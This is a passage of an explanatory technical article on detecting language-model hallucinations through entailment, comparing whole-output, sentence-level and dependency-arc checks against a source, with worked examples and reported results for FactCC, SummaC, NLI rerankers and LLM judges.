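# Detecting hallucinations by entailment: checking whole outputs, sentences and dependency arcs against a source

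## What it means for a source to support a generated statement

Language models often hallucinate, writing statements that are absent from their source or contradict it. The source is the text the model works from, such as a news article it is summarising or documents from a search engine that it uses to answer a question. An entailment-based detector takes the source and a piece of the model's output and decides whether a reader who accepts the source would also accept that piece. Some detectors judge the whole output at once, some judge each sentence, and others judge single grammatical links between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject.

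### Unsupported is not the same as untrue

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a summary hallucinated if it contains at least one span of words that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything else a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations. Because the definition does not depend on truth, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the document does not support it, while an error copied from the document does not.

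Information that a model adds to its source is unsupported even if it is true. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) describes an article about asylum seekers that mentions "Mr Juncker", whom the summarisation model BART called "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article. Such additions are common. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries and found that 862 were not in the article, of which 441 were true. Maynez and colleagues found far fewer true additions, reporting that over 90% of the hallucinations that added new material were wrong. Part of the difference is probably that they judged each summary true or false as a whole. One of their models correctly gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election but invented a Member of Parliament called Zac Goldwin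 in the same sentence, so the whole summary counted as false.

A statement that faithfully copies a false source is still fully supported by it. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, point out that "the moon is made of cheese" follows from "the moon is made of green cheese", and that a person can draw this inference without believing either sentence. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, build this principle into their test for human judges. A statement *s* passes if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, *s*", where P is the source. They leave the trustworthiness of P to other measures.

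*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) states both criteria for answers to quiz-style questions. *R* stands for the reference answers, *c* for a claim in a model's answer, and ⊨ for "gives sufficient evidence for".

- By the support criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains some *c* with *R* ⊭ *c*.
- By the correctness criterion, it is a hallucination if it contains some *c* with *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or some specific factual *c* that is false.

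The support and correctness criteria agree on a correct answer with nothing added, on a correct answer with a false detail added, and on an answer that contradicts the reference. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, which is a hallucination only by the support criterion. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for correctness and then asked language models to label the same answers. For most pairings of a judging model with an answering model, agreement with the human labels improved when the prompt asked about correctness instead of support.

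Papers use "hallucination" and "factuality" inconsistently, which can mislead a reader who moves between them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts both failings as hallucination and distinguishes "factuality hallucination" from "faithfulness hallucination", while the benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025) treats hallucination and factuality as separate. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, use "factuality" to mean support by the source and concede in a footnote that the word is ill-defined. An entailment check measures support by the source, whichever term a paper uses for it.

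### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez and colleagues sort hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. In one of their examples, the source article reports that Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London and names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival, but a model's summary includes the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the source. Another model summarising the same article wrote about "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel does not appear in it.

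Both extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations can happen to be true. The year 2016 was a true extrinsic hallucination. As an example of a true intrinsic hallucination, Maynez and colleagues imagine a journalist who writes "President Obama" when summarizing an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them.

"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have since also become labels for whole benchmarks. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) classifies RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, as intrinsic because each answer has a source to match. An invented detail in one of those answers would be extrinsic in the older sense. The older sense is more useful for comparing detectors because it distinguishes errors that wrongly combine words from the source from errors that add new words.

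### Natural language inference and its three labels

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling the relation between two texts. The premise is the text that the reader takes as given, and the hypothesis is the text under test. Suppose that the premise is this source:

> Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Monday. Cal Moss criticised Dee Park's plan on Tuesday.

The label is *entailment* for the hypothesis "Ann Reed praised a plan", *contradiction* for "Nobody has criticised Dee Park's plan", and *neutral* for "Ann Reed and Bo Lind are old friends", which the source neither entails nor contradicts. Entailment need not hold in both directions, and here "Ann Reed praised a plan" does not entail the source.

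Detectors usually reduce the three labels to two, "supported" and "not supported", and count both neutral and contradiction as "not supported". This fits the definition of hallucination, which requires only that support be missing. As Valjakka and colleagues note, *R* ⊭ *c* is a weaker condition than *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, and it covers both additions and contradictions. Merging neutral and contradiction also avoids disagreements over which one applies. For example, a reader who assumes that Ann Reed praised the plan only once will label the hypothesis "Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Tuesday" a contradiction, while a stricter reader will choose neutral because she could have praised it on both days. Both readers agree that the source does not support the sentence.

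Keeping all three NLI labels would not separate intrinsic from extrinsic errors either. Contradicting the source is a standard case of an intrinsic error, but not every intrinsic error contradicts the source. Maynez and colleagues class "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" as intrinsic because the article does not confirm it, which makes it neutral in NLI terms.

### How much may the reader know?

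Hardly any sentence follows from another by logic alone, so the definition of entailment has to allow some outside knowledge. Under the standard definition, which goes back to Ido Dagan and collaborators, a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Under the early guidelines collected in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), a reader may presuppose, for example, that a company has a chief executive, but a hypothesis does not count as entailed unless the reader can infer every part of it from the text.

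A second condition keeps this permission in check. It appears in NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a competition run by the US standards institute. With *T* for the text, *K* for background knowledge and *H* for the hypothesis, entailment requires that

*T* and *K* together entail *H*, and *K* alone does not entail *H*.

Without the second half, every source would support every well-known fact, and a summary of a football match could mention the capital of France and still count as supported.

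*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026), which checks outputs as small question-answer pairs, illustrates the rule with an accident. In the source, boiling water spills on Max's hand and seriously injures him. The first hypothesis is that water over 80 degrees Celsius spilled on Max's hand. The source gives no temperature, but the hypothesis follows from the source combined with the knowledge that water boils at 100 degrees at sea level. That knowledge alone implies nothing about Max, so both conditions hold and the source entails the hypothesis. The second hypothesis is that water reaches its boiling point at 100 degrees. The source does not entail this hypothesis, because it follows from the background knowledge alone.

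The background knowledge specifies "at sea level", but the source does not give Max's location. At a high enough altitude, water boils below 80 degrees. The first hypothesis therefore holds only if the reader assumes an ordinary altitude, as most people would. The "most likely true" standard allows this assumption, but an annotator with a stricter standard could reject the hypothesis without making a mistake.

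Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, attribute much of the disagreement among annotators to guidelines that seldom specify how much outside knowledge is allowed. In one of their cases, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Only readers who know that Masters winners receive a green jacket would see this as a paraphrase rather than a new claim. Ding and colleagues label a sentence "Out-Dependent" if the document implies it only in combination with world knowledge. They put about 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences they labelled in this class and judged about 15% plainly unfaithful. Counting the Out-Dependent sentences as hallucinations would therefore raise the reported rate from about 15% to about 24%. The sentence about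 Max's hand, which Cattan and colleagues count as supported, would be Out-Dependent under this scheme.

Korman and colleagues conclude that entailment is relative to a group of readers. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for New Zealanders, but for few others. They also object to the phrase "most likely true". From "John entered a million-ticket raffle", any sensible reader infers that John most likely lost, but the text leaves the result open, so stating in a summary that he lost would be a fabrication. They instead ask whether a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not just that it is probable. This test handles the raffle example but leaves open which reader is typical.

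Annotators can still agree when their instructions are narrow. Cattan and colleagues told theirs to rely on the source and common knowledge, and to search the web only for the meaning of terms such as "six-under-par", not to verify claims. Agreement on all three of their datasets was at least 0.67 as measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

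Because of the rule about background knowledge, the verdict can depend on how much text is tested at once. The Juncker summary passes as a whole sentence because the article and common knowledge of European politics together entail it, while common knowledge alone does not, since it includes nothing about that particular speech. The claim "Mr Juncker is President of the European Commission" fails when tested by itself, because common knowledge alone entails it. Cao and colleagues, who judge one name or title at a time, do count the title as a hallucination. Two careful annotators who apply the same definition can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same words if one judges sentences and the other judges fragments.

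### One error at three levels

Suppose that a model receives the two-sentence source about Reed and Moss and produces this output:

> Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Tuesday. Cal Moss criticised Dee Park's plan.

The first sentence gives the wrong day. This error is intrinsic because "Tuesday" occurs in the source, but is attached to a different event. A program that looked only for new words in the output would find none and miss the error. The second sentence omits the day, and an omission needs no support.

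A detector can divide sentences into smaller pieces to judge by using a dependency parse, a grammatical analysis that links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. Each link is called a dependency arc and is labeled with the dependent word's role. One word, usually the main verb, has no head and is called the root. In the first sentence of the output, the root is "praised". "Reed" depends on it as subject and "plan" as object, while "Lind" depends on "plan" as possessor. Some schemes attach "Tuesday" to "on" and "on" to "praised", while a collapsed parse includes the preposition in the label of a single arc from "praised" to "Tuesday".

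For Goyal and Durrett, the source entails an arc if it entails the relationship that the arc describes. In an example of theirs, a summary wrongly links "arrested" to "games". That arc fails, since nobody arrested any games, but the arc between "seven" and "games" passes because there were indeed seven of them. The same treatment of the running example gives these verdicts:

| Level | Piece under test | Does the source support it? |
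|---|---|---|
| Whole output | Both sentences together | No |
| Sentence | Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Tuesday. | No |
| Sentence | Cal Moss criticised Dee Park's plan. | Yes |
| Arc | praised → Reed (subject) | Yes |
| Arc | praised → plan (object) | Yes |
| Arc | plan → Lind (possessor) | Yes |
| Arc | praised → Tuesday (time) | No |

The source also supports every arc in the second sentence. An ideal reader would make these judgments, but a trained model may get any of them wrong.

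### Measuring a detector

Most outputs contain more supported material than unsupported, which makes plain accuracy a poor measure. Imagine 100 sentences, 90 of them supported and 10 not. A detector that approves everything is right 90% of the time and useless. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by taking the accuracy on each group separately and averaging the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported cases approved + share of unsupported cases rejected)

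The detector that approves everything has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as guessing. A second detector approves 81 of the 90 supported sentences and rejects 6 of the 10 unsupported ones. Its plain accuracy is 87%, lower than the first detector's 90%, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (90% + 60%) = 75%.

Many detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an output is approved. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this choice. The curve plots the share of supported cases approved against the share of unsupported cases wrongly approved, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn supported case scores higher than a randomly drawn unsupported one, with ties counting half. Suppose three supported sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsupported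 ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The supported sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the same detector approves two of the three supported sentences and rejects one of the two unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of only 58%.

A high AUC with a low balanced accuracy usually means the detector ranks cases well but has its threshold in the wrong place. Halving every score in the example leaves the AUC at 0.83, but the detector then rejects everything at a threshold of 0.5, so its balanced accuracy falls to 50%.

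### CNN/DailyMail and XSum

Most of the experiments draw on two collections of English news articles with summaries. In one, CNN/DailyMail, the summaries are several sentences long and share much of their wording with the article. Models trained on it learn to shorten sentences and join parts of them together, and their errors tend to come from the joining. Goyal and Durrett cite a summary in which two boys from Delaware are in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but the boys were in hospital after a trip there.

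XSum, short for "extreme summarisation", pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the introductory sentence that the journalist wrote for the article. It is highly abstractive, meaning that it restates the content in new words instead of copying phrases, and it often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material in about three quarters of the human-written summaries they checked. A model trained on XSum therefore learns to add unsupported material, and it invents more than a model trained on CNN/DailyMail does. Because the mixture of errors differs between the two collections, a detector that performs well on one may not perform well on the other.

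## Checking the whole output in one judgement

The coarsest entailment check treats the whole source, *D*, as the premise and the whole output, *S*, as the hypothesis. From these, a verifier estimates a single probability, *N*(*D*, *S*), that *D* entails *S*. Many detectors from 2019 and 2020 use the language model BERT, which takes the two texts as one sequence. BERT computes a vector for a marker at the start of the sequence, and a small classifier turns that vector into the probability.

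The attraction is that nothing gets lost by cutting the output up. Suppose a model summarises the source about Reed and Moss like this:

> Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Monday. The next day, she criticised Dee Park's plan.

Read alone, the second sentence could be about Cal Moss, who did criticise Park's plan. Only the first sentence shows that "she" is Ann Reed, which makes the claim unsupported. A verifier that reads both sentences together has the information to detect the error, though tests on reordered stories suggest that real models may not make full use of this context.

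A single verdict on the whole output doesn't show where the errors are. A ten-sentence summary with one wrong day gets the same label as a summary that is invented throughout. The score doesn't show how much of the text is unsupported either, because 0.4 is the estimated probability that the source entails the whole text, not the proportion of the text it supports.

The single label also becomes less informative as outputs get longer. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, then a ten-sentence output is fully supported about 60% of the time and a fifty-sentence output about 8% of the time. Nearly every long output would fail, including many that are almost entirely right.

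### Reranking summaries with NLI models

Early attempts to use NLI on summaries did not feed whole texts to the verifier, because the available models had learned from pairs of single sentences. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, worked around this by building one score for a summary out of many sentence pairs. For a summary *S* with sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and a source *D* with sentences *d*, the score is

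σ(*S*) = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ maxᵈ *N*(*d*, *s*ⱼ)

Each summary sentence gets the score of the source sentence that best supports it, and the summary's score, σ, is the average of its sentence scores. A summarisation model usually produces many candidate summaries, so Falke and colleagues used σ to rerank them and choose the one with the highest score.

The reranking test used 107 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with five candidate summaries that included both correct and incorrect ones according to human labels. A summary counted as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect. The summariser's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Reranking with two of the five NLI models raised that figure, to 45.8% and 51.4%. Two others lowered it slightly, and BERT lowered it to 28.0%.

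Falke and colleagues then used ESIM, one of the two models that had helped slightly, to rerank summaries of 100 new articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Reranking fixed 11 summaries and spoiled 14. A net change of three could easily be chance, so the result is weak evidence that reranking does harm and better evidence that ESIM's small gain did not carry over. They did not have the BERT verifier available for this test.

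To test the verifier separately from the rest of the procedure, they also collected 373 triples, each with a source sentence, a correct summary sentence and an incorrect one on the same content. A verifier fails on a triple if it scores the incorrect sentence at least as high as the correct one. The five NLI models failed on between 32.4% and 42.6% of the triples, compared with 50% for guessing and 16.1% for crowd workers.

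In one triple, the source sentence says that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife "has been opened for inspection". The incorrect summary says the home was "built for inspection". All five models gave the incorrect summary at least a 96% probability of being entailed. Falke and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shared words, and the incorrect sentence shares many with the source.

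Better models soon closed most of the gap on the triples. In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes and Herudek (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on ordinary NLI data and then on examples that people had written to fool NLI models. The model ordered 82.6% of the triples correctly, against 83.9% for the crowd workers. In one of its remaining mistakes, it gave the higher score to a sentence saying that a man called Saleh appears in several beheading videos. In the source, Saleh was talking about a militant who appears in them.

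### FactCC and its corruption rules

No verifier can confirm a summary sentence from a single source sentence if its support is spread over several. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, therefore gave their verifier, FactCC, the whole article as premise. The hypothesis was still one summary sentence, so FactCC does not check the whole output in one judgement.

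No large set of labelled summaries existed to train the model on, so a program generates one by rule. It picks a random sentence from a news article and labels it as supported, since the sentence comes from the article. It adds paraphrases with the same label, then alters the originals and the paraphrases to create unsupported examples. The table shows the rules applied to sentences about Reed and Moss.

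| Rule | What the program does | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Translates the sentence into another language and back | On Monday, Ann Reed commended Bo Lind's plan. | Supported |
| Entity swap | Replaces a name with another name from the article | Cal Moss praised Bo Lind's plan on Monday. | Not supported |
| Number swap | Replaces a number or date with another from the article | Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Tuesday. | Not supported |
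| Pronoun swap | Replaces a pronoun with another of the same grammatical type | Ann Reed praised her plan. (from "his plan") | Not supported |
| Negation | Adds "not" after an auxiliary verb, or removes it | Ann Reed has not praised the plan. (from "has praised") | Not supported |
| Noise | Repeats or deletes random words | Ann Reed praised praised Bo Lind's plan on Monday. | Unchanged |

The noise rule exists because real summaries contain slips of this kind, and a detector should not flag clumsy wording as a false statement.

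The number swap produces the wrong-day error from the earlier example, so FactCC should detect such errors well. But the swaps use only names and numbers already in the article, and no rule adds a new detail, so the training data covers intrinsic errors and almost no extrinsic ones. That was a reasonable choice for CNN/DailyMail but a poor one for XSum, where summaries often add details.

Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT on about a million such examples and tested the resulting model, FactCC, on 503 summary sentences that they had labelled by hand. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2%. The same BERT model did barely better than guessing (50%) when trained on existing datasets instead, reaching 51.5% with MultiNLI, a standard NLI collection, and 52.1% with FEVER, a fact-checking collection.

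Kryściński and colleagues also trained a version that highlights the words it classifies as wrong, which helps locate errors that a single judgement of the whole output does not locate. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, to 72.9%. Crowd workers who saw the highlights finished about 21% faster, and their agreement with one another rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

Most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors, which are hard to generate with rules. It also could not handle errors that depend on another sentence of the summary, like the "she" in the Reed example, because it checked each sentence without the others.

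### Short premises and long documents

Kryściński and colleagues' model, trained on ordinary NLI data, did no better than guessing. This probably isn't because they removed the neutral pairs before training, although that could matter, since an added detail is usually neutral. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2020) merged neutral with contradiction instead, started from the stronger RoBERTa, and still got 51.9% on the same test.

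They explain this by the length of the source articles. The average premise in MultiNLI has 22 words, while the articles in FactCC's test data average 546 words and those in Falke and colleagues' summary data average 738. A model that has seen only one-sentence premises has had no training in linking a pronoun to a name three paragraphs earlier, or in finding the relevant sentence among thirty. BERT and RoBERTa also accept only about 512 word pieces at a time, so the verifier may not receive all of a long article.

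To get long premises, Mishra and colleagues used multiple-choice reading tests. The passage becomes the premise, and the question combined with each answer option becomes a hypothesis, which the passage entails only if the option is correct. For the question "What building were the four captives inside on Tuesday?" and the answer "CNN headquarters", a rule-based converter wrote "The four captives inside on Tuesday were CNN headquarters". A neural converter produced a natural sentence for this example, but in other cases it dropped or invented information. They kept the neural converter's output only if it was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the question and answer together. Otherwise, they used the rule-based output or joined the question and answer.

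They trained RoBERTa on four converted collections and compared the results with training on MultiNLI. The last column gives the share of Falke and colleagues' articles for which the top-ranked summary was correct.

| Training data | Average premise, in words | Balanced accuracy on FactCC's test | Correct summary ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 22 | 51.9% | 49.5% |
| MultiNLI, with each article split into sentences at test time | 22 | 69.9% | 66.4% |
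| CosmosQA | 75 | 56.0% | 49.5% |
| DREAM | 110 | 75.7% | 68.2% |
| MultiRC | 252 | 82.0% | 67.2% |
| RACE | 271 | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Models trained on longer premises mostly get better results. Dataset size alone does not explain this, because although RACE is by far the largest collection, DREAM is the smallest and still beats CosmosQA by a wide margin. Premise length alone does not explain the results either. FactCC trained on full articles and reached only 74.2%, although it started from the weaker BERT, and MultiRC's premises are almost as long as RACE's.

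Another solution is to split the article. In the second row, the same MultiNLI model gained 18 points when given the article one sentence at a time, so it had learned something useful about entailment but could not apply it to a long premise. SummaC, which introduced a later detector, systematically compares ways of splitting the texts.

Long hypotheses also seem to be difficult. The RACE model ordered 86.6% of the 373 sentence triples correctly, more than the crowd workers did, but it ranked a correct summary first for only 75.7% of articles. Mishra and colleagues compare that figure with the 60.7% that Falke and colleagues obtained with ESIM, but the best earlier result was 72.0%, from BERT with the old sentence-pair score. Reading whole texts therefore improved on that result by about four articles out of 107.

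### Letting a question choose the part

Training on longer premises does not help when an output is only partly right. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps both texts whole but adds a question, and the label applies only to the texts' answers to that question. For example, standard NLI labels the premise "Jack is working in the park" and the hypothesis "Jack is sleeping in the park" a contradiction. With the question "Where is Jack?", the label is entailment, because Jack is in the park in both sentences.

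The same pair of documents can therefore have many labels. In one of their cases, a model's biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty gives his date of birth as 18 December 1949, while Wikipedia gives 27 July 1942. The biography is supported for the question "What is Lanny Flaherty's profession?" but not for "When was Lanny Flaherty born?". Their biography data has 28 questions per pair of texts on average, and a full set of answers would show fairly precisely where a biography goes wrong. But someone has to supply the questions, and an error that none of them covers will go unnoticed.

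Canby and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models, giving each a few worked examples. On the biographies, average balanced accuracy was 79.8% with the question and 59.5% without it. Much of that drop comes from the data, because the same pair can have different labels depending on the question. Without the question, a method that always picked the most common label for each pair, with ties resolved in its favour, would score 75%.

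RAGTruth, the collection of answers written from retrieved documents, is a fairer test because each answer already addresses the user's question. Without the question, the average score fell only from 72.6% to 67.8%, and GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 76.3%. Even a perfect detector would score well below 100% on this data, because GPT-4o converted it and human checkers agreed with only about 82% of the RAGTruth labels they examined.

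Having a model answer the question from each text separately and then compare the two answers worked less well on average than having it read everything together. On RAGTruth, the separate approach scored only 58.8%. Canby and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Who won the track meet?". One text might give the answer "the only girl in the class" and the other "Charlotte". The second text explains that these are the same person, but the comparison step no longer has access to it.

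### Language models as judges

Large language models can make the whole-output judgement from a prompt, without special NLI training. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a model an article, a question and an answer, and prompts it to judge whether the article supports every part of the answer. The model reasons step by step and then gives one verdict, hallucination or no hallucination. The prompt allows direct inferences from the article and additions that make no specific factual claim.

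That last exemption matters in practice because RAGAS, an automatic measure of how far a response stays within its source, counts advice and even the sentence "I don't have that information" as unsupported. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, applied RAGAS to twenty responses. All twenty fell short of a perfect score, including five that the author had judged clean.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, published the broadest recent comparison of detectors that give one verdict per output. It covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets, including code and mathematics as well as summaries. They judge whole responses partly because smaller units are hard to define consistently across such different tasks. None of the 16 detectors is a separate language model acting as judge. The nearest is self-evaluation, in which a model sees the task again with its own answer and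 grades the answer as correct or incorrect. These are its AUC scores on the two datasets that supply a source for long-form writing:

| Model grading its own output | RAGTruth | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Most of these scores are not far above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. A detector called MIND, which trains a classifier on the model's internal activations, reached 0.84 on RAGTruth with Qwen3-14B. On XSum, no detector scored above 0.70.

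The figures are weak evidence of how well a strong outside judge could do. The models are small, and the prompt has them judge their own responses for correctness instead of support by the source. The labels are also uncertain because they come from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each response with reference answers and any available context. On XSum, the reference is the journalist's own summary, which often contains unsupported material.

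Outside judges score higher. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that Jev, a model trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, had an AUC on RAGTruth of 0.79 with a generic question and 0.88 with a question about faithfulness to the source. The wording of the prompt therefore accounts for a good part of the performance.

LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines eleven human-labelled datasets, tests judges on single claims against a source document, so its scores measure how well they handle a long premise but not a long hypothesis. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists an average balanced accuracy of 76.5% for the language model Mistral-Large 2. *GauntletScore* (November 2026) reports averages of 77.9% and 77.3% for two "readers" that judge each claim in one reading. Scores differ widely between datasets, with all three systems scoring between 85% and 88% on RAGTruth but only between 60%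 and 61% on ExpertQA. Because the three systems score similarly low on ExpertQA, the cause is more likely to be the dataset or its labels than any one judge.

Even a good judge can overlook a small addition in a long answer. *Just Ask Jev* describes a RAGTruth case in which the response added "which killed 224 people", a figure absent from the source, and the judge missed it. Judges also differ in strictness. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found many more added claims in the same responses. How the two tested models compared also depended on the judge. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 30 cases and both judges came from one model family, but a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

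A language model can also locate an error, which an NLI probability cannot do, but it locates errors less reliably than it detects them. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on chains of reasoning with planted errors, a different task from checking against a source. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of the errors but located only 55.8% exactly, and it flagged 29.6% of the chains that had no planted error. OpenAI's o4-mini detected 92.0% and located 68.0%.

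## Checking each sentence against parts of the source

A detector that scores each sentence of an output separately can identify which sentence contains an error. Its designer must choose how finely to split both the output and the source, and the term "sentence-level" covers several combinations of these choices. Kryściński and colleagues split only the output, testing one summary sentence against the whole article. Falke and colleagues split both, comparing each summary sentence with each article sentence.

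Splitting the output into sentences can hide an error, for example when only a neighbouring sentence shows that "she" refers to Ann Reed. A supported sentence can also look unsupported if the source is split, because its evidence may be in two different pieces.

### The SummaC matrix

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, cut both texts into sentences and run an NLI model on every pair. The result is a matrix of entailment probabilities, with a row for each source sentence and a column for each summary sentence. They give this example for a four-sentence source and a three-sentence summary:

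| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest values in each column, which gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the third summary sentence, which is unsupported, the score would be 0.985. When the same NLI model received the whole source and the whole summary, it gave a 0.91 probability of entailment and missed the error.

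The column maxima locate the error better than the average does. In a ten-sentence summary with nine maxima of 0.98 and one of 0.04, the average would still be 0.89.

Falke and colleagues used this same scoring rule with little success two years earlier. The main difference is the verifier. When Laban and colleagues tested the rule on their benchmark, it reached a balanced accuracy of only 56.9% with an older NLI model of a type that Falke and colleagues had tested, and 72.1% with their own best NLI model.

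A column maximum depends on a single NLI judgement, which may be wrong, so the second version of SummaC uses every value in the column. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and counts the values in each. With five bins, the first column above becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, since two values are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. A small trained layer converts these counts into a score for the summary sentence, and the detector averages the sentence scores. The actual detector uses 50 bins, and its layer was trained on 10,000 of the rule-generated examples that Kryściński and colleagues made for FactCC. Binning discards which source sentence each value came from, so a score is harder to trace back to a passage than in the simpler version.

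Laban and colleagues tested both versions on a benchmark that combines six datasets of news summaries, including those of Falke, Maynez and Kryściński and their colleagues. The share of supported summaries ranges from about 7% in one dataset to 91% in another, so they report balanced accuracy and choose a separate threshold for each dataset. The histogram version averaged 74.4% and the simpler version 72.1%. The best earlier detector averaged 69.4%. It compares answers to questions about the source and the summary. Goyal and Durrett's arc-based detector averaged 64.2%.

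The simpler version did worst on the XSum summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues, which often add details. It scored 58.4% there, while a program that only checks whether the summary contains a name missing from the article scored 63.3%, and the histogram version scored 66.4%.

### How much does cutting help?

Laban and colleagues varied the size of the pieces in both the source and the output to find out which split matters. They used one NLI model trained on MultiNLI and another trained on both MultiNLI and VitaminC, a collection built from Wikipedia that pairs each claim with one passage that supports it and a similar passage that does not. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the six datasets. The histogram version needs several source pieces, so it has no scores for the unsplit source.

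| Source piece | Summary piece | MultiNLI, simple | MultiNLI, histogram | With VitaminC, simple | With VitaminC, histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4% | – | 72.1% | – |
| Whole | Sentence | 57.4% | – | 73.1% | – |
| Paragraph | Whole | 59.8% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 71.2% |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2% | 64.7% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Two sentences | Whole | 64.0% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 71.3% |
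| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| One sentence | Whole | 58.7% | 61.1% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| One sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

With MultiNLI alone, the score rises from 56.4% when both texts are kept whole to 73.5% when each summary sentence is checked against two source sentences at a time. The higher score also uses the histogram scoring rule instead of the simple one. With the simple rule throughout, the score rises to 71.2%, so splitting the texts accounts for about 15 of the 17 points.

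Adding VitaminC to the training data raises the score for uncut texts from 56.4% to 72.1%, about as much as cutting did. Cutting then adds little more, and the best score with VitaminC is 74.7%. Under the simple rule, the best arrangement leaves the source whole and cuts only the summary. Cutting the source therefore seems to help mostly because a weak verifier cannot handle the whole source as a premise. Mishra and colleagues' results also suggest this, since training on longer premises made whole articles usable.

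Splitting the summary into sentences helps more consistently. In every pair of rows, for both NLI models and both scoring rules, checking single summary sentences scores higher than checking whole summaries, though some of the gains are only a point and could be due to chance. The gain is largest when the source pieces are small, because a whole summary seldom follows from one or two source sentences.

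### When one summary sentence combines several source sentences

Summarisers often merge facts from different places into one sentence, which is called sentence fusion. Consider a sentence that the source about Reed and Moss fully supports:

> Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan, and Cal Moss criticised Dee Park's.

The first source sentence supports the first half of the output sentence and the second supports the second half, but neither entails the whole. An accurate verifier would give both pairs a low score, so the output sentence's column in a SummaC matrix would look like the column for an invented sentence.

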